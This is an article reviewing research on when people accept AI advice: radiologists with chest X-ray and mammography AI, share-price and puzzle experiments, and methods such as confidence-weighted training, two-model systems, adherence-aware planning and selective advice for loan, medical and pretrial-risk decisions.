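Berger and colleagues propose not showing people the AI's answer. In their "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and the AI judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

Their averages show why this might help. Out of 100 cases, the person disagrees with the AI in about 21 where it is right and 13 where it is wrong.

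| What settles a disagreement | Correct when the AI is right (of 21) | Correct when the AI is wrong (of 13) | Total correct (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the advice | 7 | 10 | 17–18 |
| A second person, without the advice | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| Always the AI's answer | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The second person sides with a correct AI far more often than the first person gives in to it. The second person also makes more mistakes when the AI is wrong, because cases that the AI and one person get wrong often mislead another person too. But the AI is right more often than wrong, so the gain is larger than the loss. The arrangement was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

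The last row of the table shows that, on average, the tie-breaker does no better than always using the AI's answer. Its main attraction is therefore that at least one person independently reached every final decision, which matters where the law or the public requires it. In some datasets, people with advice already did better than the AI alone, and there the tie-breaker did better than both.

Using a tie-breaker takes a second person's time in 20% to 49% of cases. The arrangement beat advice by an average of 8 points for people whose own accuracy was in the bottom third, compared with 1.9 points for the top third. It did worse than advice when the tie-breakers came from the bottom third, so a bank would want its best officers in that role. It also did worse in some versions of a task with fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time and a tie-breaker was little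 better than chance.

No one in these studies worked under the arrangement. Berger and colleagues calculated its accuracy by pairing answers that people had given without advice. A real tie-breaker would probably know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and could guess that the case was difficult. The arrangement also changes the first officer's job, because a colleague can now overrule her.

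### Radiologists, judges and managers

Professionals have more training and more at stake than online participants. The most detailed evidence on how professionals respond to an AI's stated probabilities comes from an experiment with radiologists reading chest X-rays. In that experiment, the radiologists gave too little weight to the AI.

 

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-analysed the same data and also found that radiologists neglected the AI's advice. It also reports that the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. According to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the radiologists knew that the AI's probabilities were well calibrated, but many still overrode confident predictions with their own less accurate judgements.

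The study of radiologists contradicts the premise that people always accept confident advice, but it doesn't give an acceptance rate, because the radiologists answered with probabilities. A re-analysis looked at how much they changed their estimates when the AI's probability was above 66% or below 33%. They changed them more when the AI contradicted a near-certain opinion than when they were undecided, possibly because an estimate near 0% or 100% has more room to move.

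The experiment also had several designs, and most radiologists never judged the same case both with and without the AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reports that 159 of the 227 radiologists in the data read separate sets of cases with and without it. Another 33 read each case both ways in separate sessions, and 35 saw the AI's predictions when they reviewed 50 cases a second time.

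#### Evidence from hospitals

Field studies show what professionals do in their normal work, but they usually record only whether the AI flagged a case. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it reported a clot and 97% of the time when it reported none. Much of this agreement would have occurred without the AI, since radiologists can identify many clots and clear scans themselves.

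Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned to trust the AI, although changes in the software or the patients could also have contributed. Individual radiologists differed even more, with some rejecting half of the positive findings and others accepting nearly all. A designer who measured acceptance in the first few months, or from a few volunteers, could get a very misleading figure.

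ScreenTrustCAD, a breast-screening trial, found much stronger resistance. Two radiologists and an AI each assessed the mammograms of nearly 55,000 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests, according to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, compared the outcomes by who raised the flag. The recall and cancer rates below come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and the last column gives their product.

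| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

When only the AI raised a flag, the radiologists dismissed it 95% of the time. They were about three times as likely to recall a woman when only a colleague raised one, although the AI's flags led to twice as many detected cancers. This suggests that they gave the AI too little weight. But the 22% figure covers only the women they chose to recall, and they may have picked out the AI's most convincing cases. The investigators planned to follow up the women over time to find out how many cancers the radiologists missed.

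Neither hospital study can test the cutoff rule, because a flag doesn't distinguish between levels of confidence above some threshold. The radiologists in the screening trial may have accepted nearly all of the AI's strongest flags and dismissed the many weak ones, which would fit the rule with a high cutoff.

Professionals can also follow an AI when they shouldn't. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, dropped from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested nothing was there. Eye-tracking showed that the radiologists also looked at those images less closely. An officer who relies on software to flag risky loans might likewise check a loan less carefully when it has no flag, even if the designer never meant a missing flag as advice.

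#### Courts and companies

There is less evidence about judges and managers. The re-arrest predictions in Berger and colleagues' collection came from laypeople recruited online, who saw short descriptions of real offenders and a risk tool's prediction. Nobody's freedom depended on their answers. A judge has to answer for releasing someone who commits another crime, so judges may accept the tool's predictions at a different rate than the laypeople did.

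In the field experiment at a car-parts retailer described earlier, merchants overrode about 71% of a tool's recommendations. This contradicts the idea that professionals accept most advice by default. But like the hospital figures, this overall rate can't show whether acceptance jumps at some level of confidence or rises smoothly.

### The shape of the acceptance curve

In studies that varied the AI's confidence and could observe or estimate how often people switched to its answer, acceptance rose with confidence. In the logic puzzles, acceptance of correct advice rose from under 20% to a little over 60%, so people sometimes accepted the least confident advice and often rejected the most confident. These are averages, so each person could still have a cutoff, a level of AI confidence above which they always accept advice. But the photograph experiments suggest that any such cutoff would have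 to vary from case to case with the person's own confidence.

Which model a designer should choose can depend on how steep the curve is. Of the two invented loan models discussed earlier, model B is better under the cutoff rule, but model A is better if people accept low-confidence advice more than 52% as often as high-confidence advice. In the logic puzzles, people accepted low-confidence advice about 30% as often as high-confidence advice when the advice was correct, and about 40% as often when it was wrong. If loan officers behaved like this, a designer using the cutoff rule would still choose the right model.

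Assuming that people always accept confident advice would lead to the wrong choice of decision aid for officers who behaved like the participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Those participants adopted at least 61% of low-confidence suggestions. The threshold is 52% of the adoption rate for confident suggestions, so they exceeded it even if they adopted every confident one. They would probably have given some of the same answers without the AI, however, so the true rate could be below the threshold. The two studies may differ because of the display, since only the logic puzzles came with a label that told people when the AI was unsure.

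The height of the curve varies at least as much as its slope. In the earlier example, where running model B takes away 0.2 points per file, the model is worth running only if the officer accepts at least 79% of its confident advice. If loan officers differed as much as the radiologists who worked with the blood-clot software, the bank would gain from giving the system to some of them and lose from giving it to others.

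## Self-confidence, trust and models trained on them

Under the cutoff rule, the loan officer treats two recommendations alike if the AI is 80% confident in both, even if she is certain about one borrower and has no idea about the other. The photograph experiments by Tejeda and colleagues cast doubt on whether people behave this way. A simple test is to hold the AI's stated reliability fixed and see whether people accept its advice less often when they feel surer of their own answer.

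### How much self-confidence matters

*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* makes this comparison. Its 121 participants read short summaries of companies' earnings calls and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over three days. They answered on a slider from −100 (fall) to 100 (rise), saw an AI's prediction, and answered again. The screen gave the AI's accuracy as either 51% or 80%, chosen at random for each question. The researchers measured self-confidence as the distance of the first answer from zero and split it at the median. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's prediction after first predicting the opposite.

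| Self-confidence | AI's stated accuracy 51% | AI's stated accuracy 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39.8% | 44.9% |
| High | 16.0% | 29.8% |

Average acceptance rose only from 27% when the AI's stated accuracy was 51% to 36% when it was 80%. If everyone had the same cutoff somewhere between those two accuracies, they would have accepted none of the advice at 51% and all of it at 80%. Self-confidence made about twice as much difference, with average acceptance of 23% when it was high and 42% when it was low. Unsure people accepted advice from the 51% AI more often than sure people accepted advice from the 80% AI.

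Part of this pattern may come from the slider. Someone who starts at 90 has to move 90 points to change sides, while someone who starts at 5 has to move only 5. If the advice moved everyone the same distance, unsure people would switch more often without considering whether they were sure enough to ignore the AI. This would still contradict the cutoff rule, under which a person's starting point doesn't matter. The researchers also could not assign self-confidence at random, so the questions that made people feel sure may have differed in other ways.

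Unsure people accepted more advice than confident people, but they were no better at choosing which advice to accept. They accepted 41% of the correct predictions and 43% of the wrong ones, while confident people accepted 28% and 21%. The paper proposes changing how confident people feel, for example by rewording the text they read, and estimates that this could improve team performance by nearly 50%. That figure is the relative increase in acceptance of correct advice, from 28% to 41%, not an increase in accuracy. Lowering everyone's self-confidence would also raise acceptance of wrong advice from 21% to 43%. To avoid this, the system would have to identify which of its predictions were wrong, and it could then correct them instead.

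*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found the same relationship with visual pattern puzzles. Twenty-seven students chose one of eight answers, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw the AI's answer. They knew only that the AI had been about 76% accurate in the past, so its stated reliability was the same on every puzzle. In the 206 cases where the AI disagreed with the student, students adopted its answer 82% of the time when their confidence was 1 and 36% when it was 5.

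After adjusting for whether the student and the AI were right, the researchers estimated that each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). For someone with a 50% chance of adopting it, one more point would lower that to 37%. The sample is small, and the researchers chose this analysis after collecting the data. The reported percentages also imply that the AI was right in only 108 of the 206 disagreements, so refusing its advice did less harm than the 76% suggests.

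#### Beliefs about the AI

People's opinion of the AI also matters, and it can differ from the confidence the AI displays. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured this opinion separately from self-confidence. Its 240 participants checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, making ten decisions in each task. Before each decision, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and rated both the AI's chance of being right next time and their own ability.

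In a statistical model that included both ratings, the odds that participants let the AI answer were about 21% higher for each 10-point increase in their belief in the AI, and about 14% lower for each 10-point increase in their self-confidence. Letting the AI answer is somewhat different from accepting its advice, because participants chose before they saw its answer and so couldn't judge whether it looked right.

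After each outcome, people changed their opinion of the AI in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have according to probability theory. Their experience on one task also affected their opinion of the AI on the next. The AI was right 90% of the time on pictures and 30% on grammar, and the results imply that people rated it about 5 points higher at the start of a new task if they had just done pictures rather than grammar. (Biswas and colleagues emphasize a stronger link between people's ratings in successive tasks, but part of that link probably exists because some people are optimistic about AI in general.) A loan officer who has seen software do well on car loans might therefore trust it a little more on mortgages, however confident it seems there.

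In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) found similar effects in a more open-ended task. They asked 200 people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat, and let them request a plan written by an AI. When people's self-confidence was one standard deviation higher, their odds of requesting the plan were about 80% lower. Self-confidence made much less difference to how closely people followed the plan once they had it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between their final plan and the AI's was only 0.03 lower. Self-confidence may therefore matter most when people can choose whether to look at the advice.

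In a second study, Colombatto and colleagues randomly chose which of 300 people received the AI's plan. Receiving it raised people's confidence in themselves as well as in the AI. This complicates training a model on self-confidence, because the model's advice may change that confidence.

### Training for people who listen when unsure

Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, replaced the cutoff on the model's confidence with one on the person's. A person accepts the recommendation if their confidence in their own answer, C, is at or below their cutoff, τ, and otherwise keeps their own answer, regardless of the model's confidence.

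A designer rarely knows τ, which can differ between people and from one moment to the next, so the method treats it as random. Let F(C) be the chance that the cutoff is below C, which means that the person ignores the advice. The team's expected loss on a training case is then

F(C) × (loss from the person's answer) + (1 − F(C)) × (loss from the model's answer).

Training can't change the person's answer, so the designer can drop the first part. The rest is the ordinary training loss with the weights mentioned earlier, which are proportional to 1 − F(C), the chance that the person's cutoff is at least as high as their self-confidence.

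Suppose the loan officer's cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. If she is 90% sure about a file, her cutoff is at least 0.9 with probability 0.2, so the file gets a weight of 0.2. A file she is 60% sure about gets a weight of 0.8, so a mistake there counts four times as much in training. The simpler weight 1 − C would give 0.1 and 0.4, which have the same ratio, so it would lead to the same model.

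Like the weights of Wolczynski and colleagues, these don't depend on the model, so the designer can fix them before training. They also don't depend on whether the person is right. If the officer is 90% sure but usually wrong, the file still gets a weight of 0.2, because the designer assumes she probably won't listen to the advice. Mahmood and colleagues compared these weights with ones based on people's actual accuracy, using simulated decisions about college applicants. Weights based on self-confidence did better, especially when self-confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. This was to be expected, because the simulated people followed the self-confidence rule exactly.

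In the simulations, the method helped most when an ordinarily trained model was good at the same cases as the person. When their strengths differed, ordinary training already produced a useful model. Even with a wrong guess about how people's cutoffs vary, the method usually produced a better model than ordinary training, but not when the true cutoffs were mostly very high or very low.

#### A test with real people

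Mahmood and colleagues then tested the method on photographs of five kinds of familiar objects, such as churches and golf balls, and five dog breeds. To estimate self-confidence, they had about nine people label each of 500 photographs and measured how many agreed with the most common answer. They trained a network to predict this agreement for the other photographs, and used the simple weight 1 − C to train the new classifier.

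In the main experiment, 130 people each labelled 18 photographs with help from either the new classifier or an ordinary one, assigned at random. The figures for people working alone come from the earlier labelling study, which used different photographs.

| Photographs | People alone | Standard AI | Reweighted AI | People with standard AI | People with reweighted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
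| Dogs | 46% | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All | 66% | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

People were 7 points more accurate with the reweighted AI than with the standard one, although the reweighted AI itself was 6 points less accurate. The method lowered the AI's accuracy on objects, where people needed little help, to raise it on dogs. This is stronger evidence than Bansal and colleagues had for their own method, which they tested without human subjects and which made actual outcomes worse on every real dataset.

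The paper describes the increase from 82% to 86% on objects as insignificant in its text but marks it as significant at the 0.001 level in its table. If each group gave half of the 1,144 answers on objects, a simple comparison yields a p-value of about 0.06, so the text is probably right. Either way, people did no worse on objects with an AI that was 23 points less accurate there, so they must have ignored much of its bad advice.

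The experiment doesn't show that self-confidence is the best basis for the weights. People were less confident and less accurate on dogs, so weighting by their error rates would have led to a similar model. The researchers also didn't include a model trained on the cutoff rule for comparison.

They also stopped training both classifiers at about 65% accuracy, because fully trained ones would have left people with little to contribute. As with Bansal and colleagues' method, the trade-off arises only if the AI can't do well on everything.

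#### Certain acceptance under a different condition

This method still assumes that people always accept the advice, but only when their self-confidence is at or below the cutoff. The results for dogs suggest that people rejected a good deal of it. With the reweighted AI, their accuracy was 64%, compared with 46% for people alone and 71% for the AI. They therefore obtained about 72% of the gain available from following the AI, compared with about 60% for the standard AI. Some may have felt sure enough to ignore the advice, as the method allows, but others may have been unsure and rejected it anyway.

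If unsure people refuse the same share of advice from every model, the designer still chooses the right model, as in the earlier example with a fixed share of refusals. The designer may choose the wrong one if people refuse a larger share of advice from some models than from others.

### When acceptance depends on past agreement

Amin and colleagues expect this because they think people lose trust in an AI that contradicts them on cases they feel sure about. Their evidence comes from earlier experiments, including one by Lu and Yin (2021).

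In their model, people ignore advice on cases they feel sure about. On the other cases, they accept it with probability 1 − D, where D is the share of the sure cases on which the AI's advice contradicts their judgment. If the advice contradicts the loan officer's judgment on 20% of the files she feels sure about, she accepts 80% of it on the rest.

Let H be the person's error rate on the unsure cases and M the AI's. The person follows the AI with probability 1 − D and otherwise relies on their own judgement, so the final error rate on these cases is

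(1 − D)M + DH = M + D(H − M).

The AI's recommendations don't change errors on the cases where people are sure, so the designer should minimize M + D(H − M). The first term falls as the AI becomes more accurate where people are unsure, and the second rises as the AI contradicts them more where they are sure. The second term also grows as the AI gets better on the unsure cases, because each refusal then wastes better advice.

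Suppose the officer is wrong on 40% of the files she feels unsure about, and the bank can choose between two models.

| | Contradicts her on sure files | AI's errors on unsure files | Advice she accepts on unsure files | Final errors on unsure files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30% | 10% | 70% | 19% |
| Model Y | 10% | 15% | 90% | 17.5% |

Model Y is better because she accepts its advice more often. A designer who assumed that she always accepts advice when unsure would choose model X, because it makes fewer errors on the files she is unsure about.

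The two goals can conflict within a single model, because being right on the unsure cases often means departing from people's judgement, while agreeing with them on the sure cases means imitating it. For simple linear models, Amin and colleagues prove that the accuracy lost on the unsure cases for each unit of agreement gained can grow without limit. As a model approaches the version that agrees most with people, each small adjustment adds less and less agreement, but if the two goals still conflict, the loss of accuracy doesn't shrink in the same way.

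They conclude that one model is not enough, but whether that is true depends on how flexible the model is. A sufficiently flexible model could imitate people on some cases and follow the evidence on others. Their solution does this by combining two models into a larger system.

### Using two models

One of the two models learns to predict the true outcome, with more weight on cases where people are unsure. The other learns to predict the person's own answer, with more weight on cases where they are sure. The software shows only one recommendation per case. If it could behave like model Y on files where the officer is sure and like model X on files where she is unsure, she would accept 90% of the advice on the unsure files, and her final error rate on them would fall to 13%.

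Ideally, the software would choose between the models according to how sure the person feels. Since it usually can't observe this, Amin and colleagues have it show the recommendation of whichever model is more confident. They prove that this shortcut loses almost no accuracy, but the proof relies heavily on two conditions. The imitating model has to be at least as confident as the other model whenever the person is sure. Where the person is unsure but the imitating model is still the more confident one, it has to be nearly as accurate as the other model.

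They tested the system on the photographs of objects and dogs. Simulated people, who were right 65.1% of the time alone, gave these results:

| AI | AI alone | Simulated people with this AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree with people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained for cases where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained on the team loss above | 65.0% | 70.9% |
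| Two models with the shortcut | 82.6% | 75.1% |

In the simulation, the two-model system performed best, with a team accuracy 6 points above the standard AI's. The simulated people followed the acceptance rule that Amin and colleagues propose, with cutoffs drawn at random between 0.6 and 0.8. The results therefore show what would happen if the rule were true, and can't be evidence for it.

The two-model system on its own was also far more accurate than the others. Under almost any account of human behaviour, people would make better decisions with an AI that is right 83% of the time than with one that is right 70%. The comparison includes no ordinary AI of similar accuracy, although the researchers deliberately stopped training each model at about 65%. Anyone who accepted all of the two-model system's advice would be right 82.6% of the time, 7.5 percentage points more often than the simulated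 people.

A version with exact information about when the simulated people felt sure had a team accuracy of 74.8%, slightly lower than the shortcut's. It was also slightly less accurate on its own, at 80.4%. This suggests that the system's overall accuracy mattered at least as much as its ability to agree at the right moments.

The single model trained on the team loss gives a better idea of what modelling behaviour adds. It raised team accuracy by 1.8 points over the standard AI even though it was 5 points less accurate on its own, so greater accuracy can't explain the gain. The model trained only for cases where people are unsure achieved nearly half of that gain, and taking trust into account added the other 0.9 points.

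#### Do contradictions reduce acceptance this much?

Mahmood and colleagues' experiment allows a rough check because it used real people and the same kinds of photographs. People working alone and the standard AI were each right on 86% of objects, while the reweighted AI was right on 63%. If the AIs' errors were unrelated to people's, the standard AI's answer would differ from a person's on about 25% of objects, and the reweighted AI's on 40% to 45%.

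If people felt sure about the objects and unsure about the dogs, Amin and colleagues' rule predicts that they would accept about 75% of the standard AI's advice on dogs, but only 55% to 60% of the reweighted AI's. But the share of the available gain calculated above was higher with the reweighted AI (72%) than with the standard one (60%).

These shares measure acceptance only approximately, and 18 photographs may be too few for people to lose trust in an AI. People might also forgive a system's mistakes on golf balls if they see that it identifies dogs well. Still, the experiment showed no sign of the predicted effect. If the effect is weaker than the rule assumes, a designer who relies on the rule will give up too much accuracy to gain agreement.

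The study by Biswas and colleagues suggests that some effect is likely. Experience with the AI on one task changed people's expectations of it on another, but a 60-point difference in its accuracy changed them by only about 5 points. Participants saw the correct answers, however, and without that feedback people may rely more on whether the AI agrees with them.

### Agreeing with people's mistakes

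If people trust an AI more when it agrees with them, that could entrench their errors. Suppose the officer feels sure about 50 files and is wrong on 5. An AI that is right on all 50 contradicts her on those 5, so under Amin and colleagues' rule she accepts only 90% of its advice on other files. If she were wrong on 15, she would accept only 70%, even though the AI would still be right on all 50.

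An AI that copied her 5 mistakes would keep her full trust. Suppose she is unsure about another 50 files, on which she is wrong 40% of the time alone and the AI is wrong 10% of the time. On these files, she makes 6.5 errors on average with the accurate AI, and 5 with the AI that copies her on the files she is sure about. The rule therefore favours the AI that confirms her mistakes.

This advantage depends on the assumption that she never changes her mind when she feels sure. In the share-price study, highly self-confident people accepted 28% of the correct advice that contradicted them. If the officer did the same, the accurate AI would correct 1.4 of her 5 mistakes on average. That would nearly cancel the 1.5 errors avoided by copying her.

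Amin and colleagues acknowledge that an AI trained for agreement can reinforce poor decisions. People using the imitating model were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 65.1% when they worked alone. The two-model system is meant to avoid this by offering independent advice when people are unsure. But it still imitates them when they feel sure, even if they are wrong. This problem doesn't appear in their main simulation of college admissions because, by default, the simulated people are always right when they feel sure.

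The imitating model's confidence estimates how likely the officer is to give a certain answer. If the bank displayed it as "repay, 85% confident", she would naturally take it as the borrower's chance of repaying. She might also take the model's agreement with her as independent support for her judgement and check the file less carefully. A manager who treated that agreement as a second opinion would be misled too.

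Under Amin and colleagues' rule, software that showed no recommendation on the files she felt sure about would keep her trust just as well as software that copied her, because neither would contradict her. It would also avoid endorsing her mistakes.

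## Advice designed for people who follow only some of it

A designer who expects people to reject some advice can change the advice without changing the model that produces it. The aid can stay silent on files where the officer feels sure, recommend a different action, or display a different confidence level. Each change needs its own data, and some carry risks that retraining a model does not.

### Recommending a different action

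Grand-Clément and Pauphilet call what people do without advice the baseline policy. In their model, a person follows the recommendation at each step with probability θ and otherwise follows the baseline policy. The designer can't change θ or the baseline, so the task is to find the recommendations that work best given both.

A medical version of their simplest example shows why the best action can be bad advice. A doctor can start a patient on the usual treatment, which earns nothing in the next period, or on a new one, which earns 0.1 points. After either treatment, the right follow-up makes the patient well, which earns 1 point in every later period, and the wrong follow-up earns nothing. The doctor follows up the usual treatment correctly out of habit, but she has never prescribed the new one, and her habit would lead her to follow it up wrongly. Each period counts half as much as the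 one before.

The usual treatment is worth 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on, or 0.5 points. The new treatment with the right follow-up is worth 0.55, so it is the best choice for a doctor who follows all advice. But if she follows each recommendation with probability θ, a patient who has started the new treatment can expect 0.1 + θ points from then on, compared with 1 point on the usual treatment. Recommending the new treatment therefore helps only if she follows more than 90% of the advice.

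| Share of advice she follows | Recommend the usual treatment | Recommend the new one, with correct follow-up advice for both | Plan that assumes she follows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 90% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.455 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.275 |

The last column uses Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's own example of a plan that is optimal under full compliance. This plan does even worse because it recommends the wrong follow-up to the usual treatment. A designer who assumes full compliance has no reason to fix that recommendation, since a doctor who followed all the others would never need it.

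Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any acceptance rate between 0 and 100%, there are problems where a plan that ignores refusals leaves people worse off than no advice would, with no upper limit on the harm. A plan that takes refusals into account can't be worse than no advice, because it can always recommend what people already do. It is also no harder to compute, because the designer can replace the consequences of each action with a weighted average of those consequences and those of what people already do, then use standard planning methods.

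#### When a designer can ignore refusals

For one-off decisions such as single loan files, the best recommendation stays the same if people refuse all recommendations at the same rate, just as the choice between models did earlier. Refusals also don't change the best plan when the acceptance rate is close enough to 100%, though how close depends on the problem. Where people's habits already achieve the best result, the designer can recommend those habits.

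What people do when they refuse advice can matter as much as how often they refuse it. In a simulation of machine maintenance, the operator made no repairs when refusing advice. The plan designed for full compliance was still the best one if the operator followed at least 88% of the advice, but at lower rates it lost up to 13.3% of the achievable value. If the operator's habit was instead to repair the machine once it broke down, the largest loss was 4%. In a simulated drug-dosing problem, the largest loss was 6.5% if the doctor's habit was to give low doses and almost zero if it was to give high ones.

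The main objection to this approach is that it treats refusals as random. If the doctor refuses the new treatment mainly for patients whom it would harm, a designer who treats those refusals as random may drop a recommendation that was working well. The approach also assumes that her habits are fixed. In the example, teaching her the right follow-up would make the new treatment the better recommendation at any acceptance rate, but she will not learn it from software that no longer recommends the treatment.

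Some field evidence supports changing recommendations that people are likely to refuse. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a project in Alibaba's warehouses, where software recommends a box size for each order. The software did not account for items that fold or compress, and workers sometimes chose another box. Researchers changed the recommendations that workers had more than a 50% chance of overruling, which reduced refusals by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. Some of this gain may have come from better recommendations, since the workers had information that the software lacked.

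#### Learning the acceptance rate while advising

A designer may not know θ in advance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, propose a method that learns it during use, with a separate acceptance rate for each action in each situation:

1. Assume that people accept all advice, and compute the best plan on that basis.
2. Use the plan for one episode, such as one patient's course of treatment, and record which recommendations the person accepts.
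3. Lower the estimated acceptance rates to fit the record, but keep them somewhat too high, by a margin that shrinks as data accumulate.
4. Compute a new plan and repeat.

The method starts by assuming that people will always accept its advice, as a designer who ignores refusals would, but it treats this only as a first guess. The high initial estimates make untried advice look attractive, so the software tries it and lowers the estimate if people refuse.

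Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of episodes in which the advice falls short of the best possible by more than a tolerance ε. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the limit is proportional to H²S²A/ε², where H is the number of decisions in an episode, S the number of situations and A the number of actions. The limit for a comparable general-purpose method has H³ in place of H², so it is about ten times higher for episodes of ten decisions. But Chen and colleagues' limit applies only if the designer already knows people's habits and the effects of each action.

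This method has a weakness because it learns from real decisions. With a doctor who accepts half of all advice, it would begin by recommending the new treatment, which does harm when only half of the advice is followed. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest the opposite approach when the designer knows only a range for the acceptance rate. Planning for the lowest rate in that range gives the best guaranteed result. This is safer for patients, but if the true rate is higher, the software may never recommend the action that would have shown this.

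Chen and colleagues also let the software withhold advice, and they subtract a penalty β each time it gives any. The software then gives advice only where doing so, followed by the best advice afterwards, is worth at least β more than leaving the person alone. By trying different values of β, a designer can rank situations by how important advice is in each.

### Advising only when it is likely to help

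For one-off decisions, choosing when to give advice is usually more useful than recommending a second-best action. Wolczynski and colleagues developed a method for this in two papers. In both, the expert decides first, and the software then displays either advice that contradicts the decision or nothing.

In the 2024 paper, Wolczynski and colleagues compare the expected loss with and without advice. For yes-or-no questions where all errors cost the same, the comparison has a simple form. Let q be the probability that the contradicting advice is right, p the probability that the expert accepts it, and α the cost of resolving a disagreement, as a fraction of the cost of an error. Exactly one of the two answers is right, so switching raises the chance of a correct decision from 1 − q to q. The software should speak if

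p(2q − 1) > α.

If ten disagreements are as bad as one error, α is 0.1. Advice that the officer would accept half the time is worth showing if it is more than 60% likely to be right. If she would accept it only 20% of the time, that threshold rises to 75%. If she would accept it 10% of the time or less, the software should not show it, however likely it is to be right.

The estimate of p comes from practice cases the expert works through first, where mistakes do no harm. She records an answer and her confidence in it, sees advice from an ordinary model, and accepts or rejects the advice. The 2022 paper predicts acceptance mainly from her self-confidence, while the 2024 paper adds the AI's confidence in its advice, so the newer method can favour more convincing advice. The advice takes the form of simple rules, and the confidence shown is the share of training cases on which the rule was right.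 The method therefore has to convince a confident expert by finding a more reliable rule rather than by exaggerating.

#### Results with simulated experts

The 2022 paper tested the method on the simulated people discussed earlier. The table shows the percentage of wrong final decisions for people who accept advice mostly, but not only, where they are weak. These results include no penalty for disagreements, and the new method was given perfect information about which advice people would accept.

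| Dataset | No AI | Accuracy-only adviser | Adviser that uses past decisions | Adviser that also predicts acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers (synthetic) | 9.3 | 17.7 | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| Gaussian (synthetic) | 25.1 | 26.4 | 25.1 | 25.0 |
| Adult income | 17.1 | 17.3 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| FICO credit | 22.9 | 24.1 | 21.5 | 21.1 |
| Employee departures | 37.3 | 38.1 | 36.2 | 36.4 |

The accuracy-only adviser left people worse off than having no AI on all five datasets. But most of the improvement over that adviser came from using people's past decisions. Predicting whether people would accept the advice reduced errors by at most another 0.9 percentage points, and by at most 0.4 on real data.

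Predicting whether people will accept advice helps more when the disagreement cost is high or when people accept the wrong advice. For simulated people who accepted advice only where they were already strong, the new method gave no advice and did no harm on any dataset, while the accuracy-only adviser made all of them perform worse. The prediction doesn't have to be very accurate. In tests on the FICO data with a disagreement cost of 0.3, Wolczynski and colleagues found that the method generally beat the adviser that used only past decisions when it predicted acceptance correctly 60% to 85% of the time, depending on the pattern of acceptance.

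In one case from the 2024 paper, a simulated cardiologist diagnoses heart disease correctly in 90% of men and 60% of women, but is 97.5% confident in every diagnosis. Advice on women could help a great deal, but the cardiologist would reject most of it. The method gave fewer but more accurate and more confident recommendations, and it corrected more errors than an ordinary model while causing fewer disagreements. In another simulation, the expert was right 83% of the time and an ordinary model 78%. The ordinary model's advice made decisions worse even when disagreements carried no penalty, while the method's advice either helped or did no harm.

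All of this evidence comes from simulated people who behave as the researchers specify. Real people's acceptance may change once the software becomes selective, as it did in the experiment on personal finance decisions.

#### An experiment with real forecasts

Noti and Chen tested selective advice on 1,096 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each participant read descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated the risk that each defendant would break the terms of release before trial. Some participants then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. In an earlier experiment on the same task, people's first estimates were more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of cases, and in about a third of those cases, seeing the algorithm's estimate made people's estimates worse.

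To decide when to show the algorithm's estimate, Noti and Chen trained a second model on 6,250 estimates by 250 people. It uses the case and both estimates to predict whether the algorithm's is closer to the truth than the person's. It doesn't need data on whether people accept the algorithm's advice.

The score in the table is 1 minus the squared difference between the final estimate and the outcome, averaged over all cases. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. Acceptance means switching to exactly the algorithm's number when it differed from one's own.

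| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| At random times | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| When the second model predicted it would help | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Exactly when it was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 72.3% |

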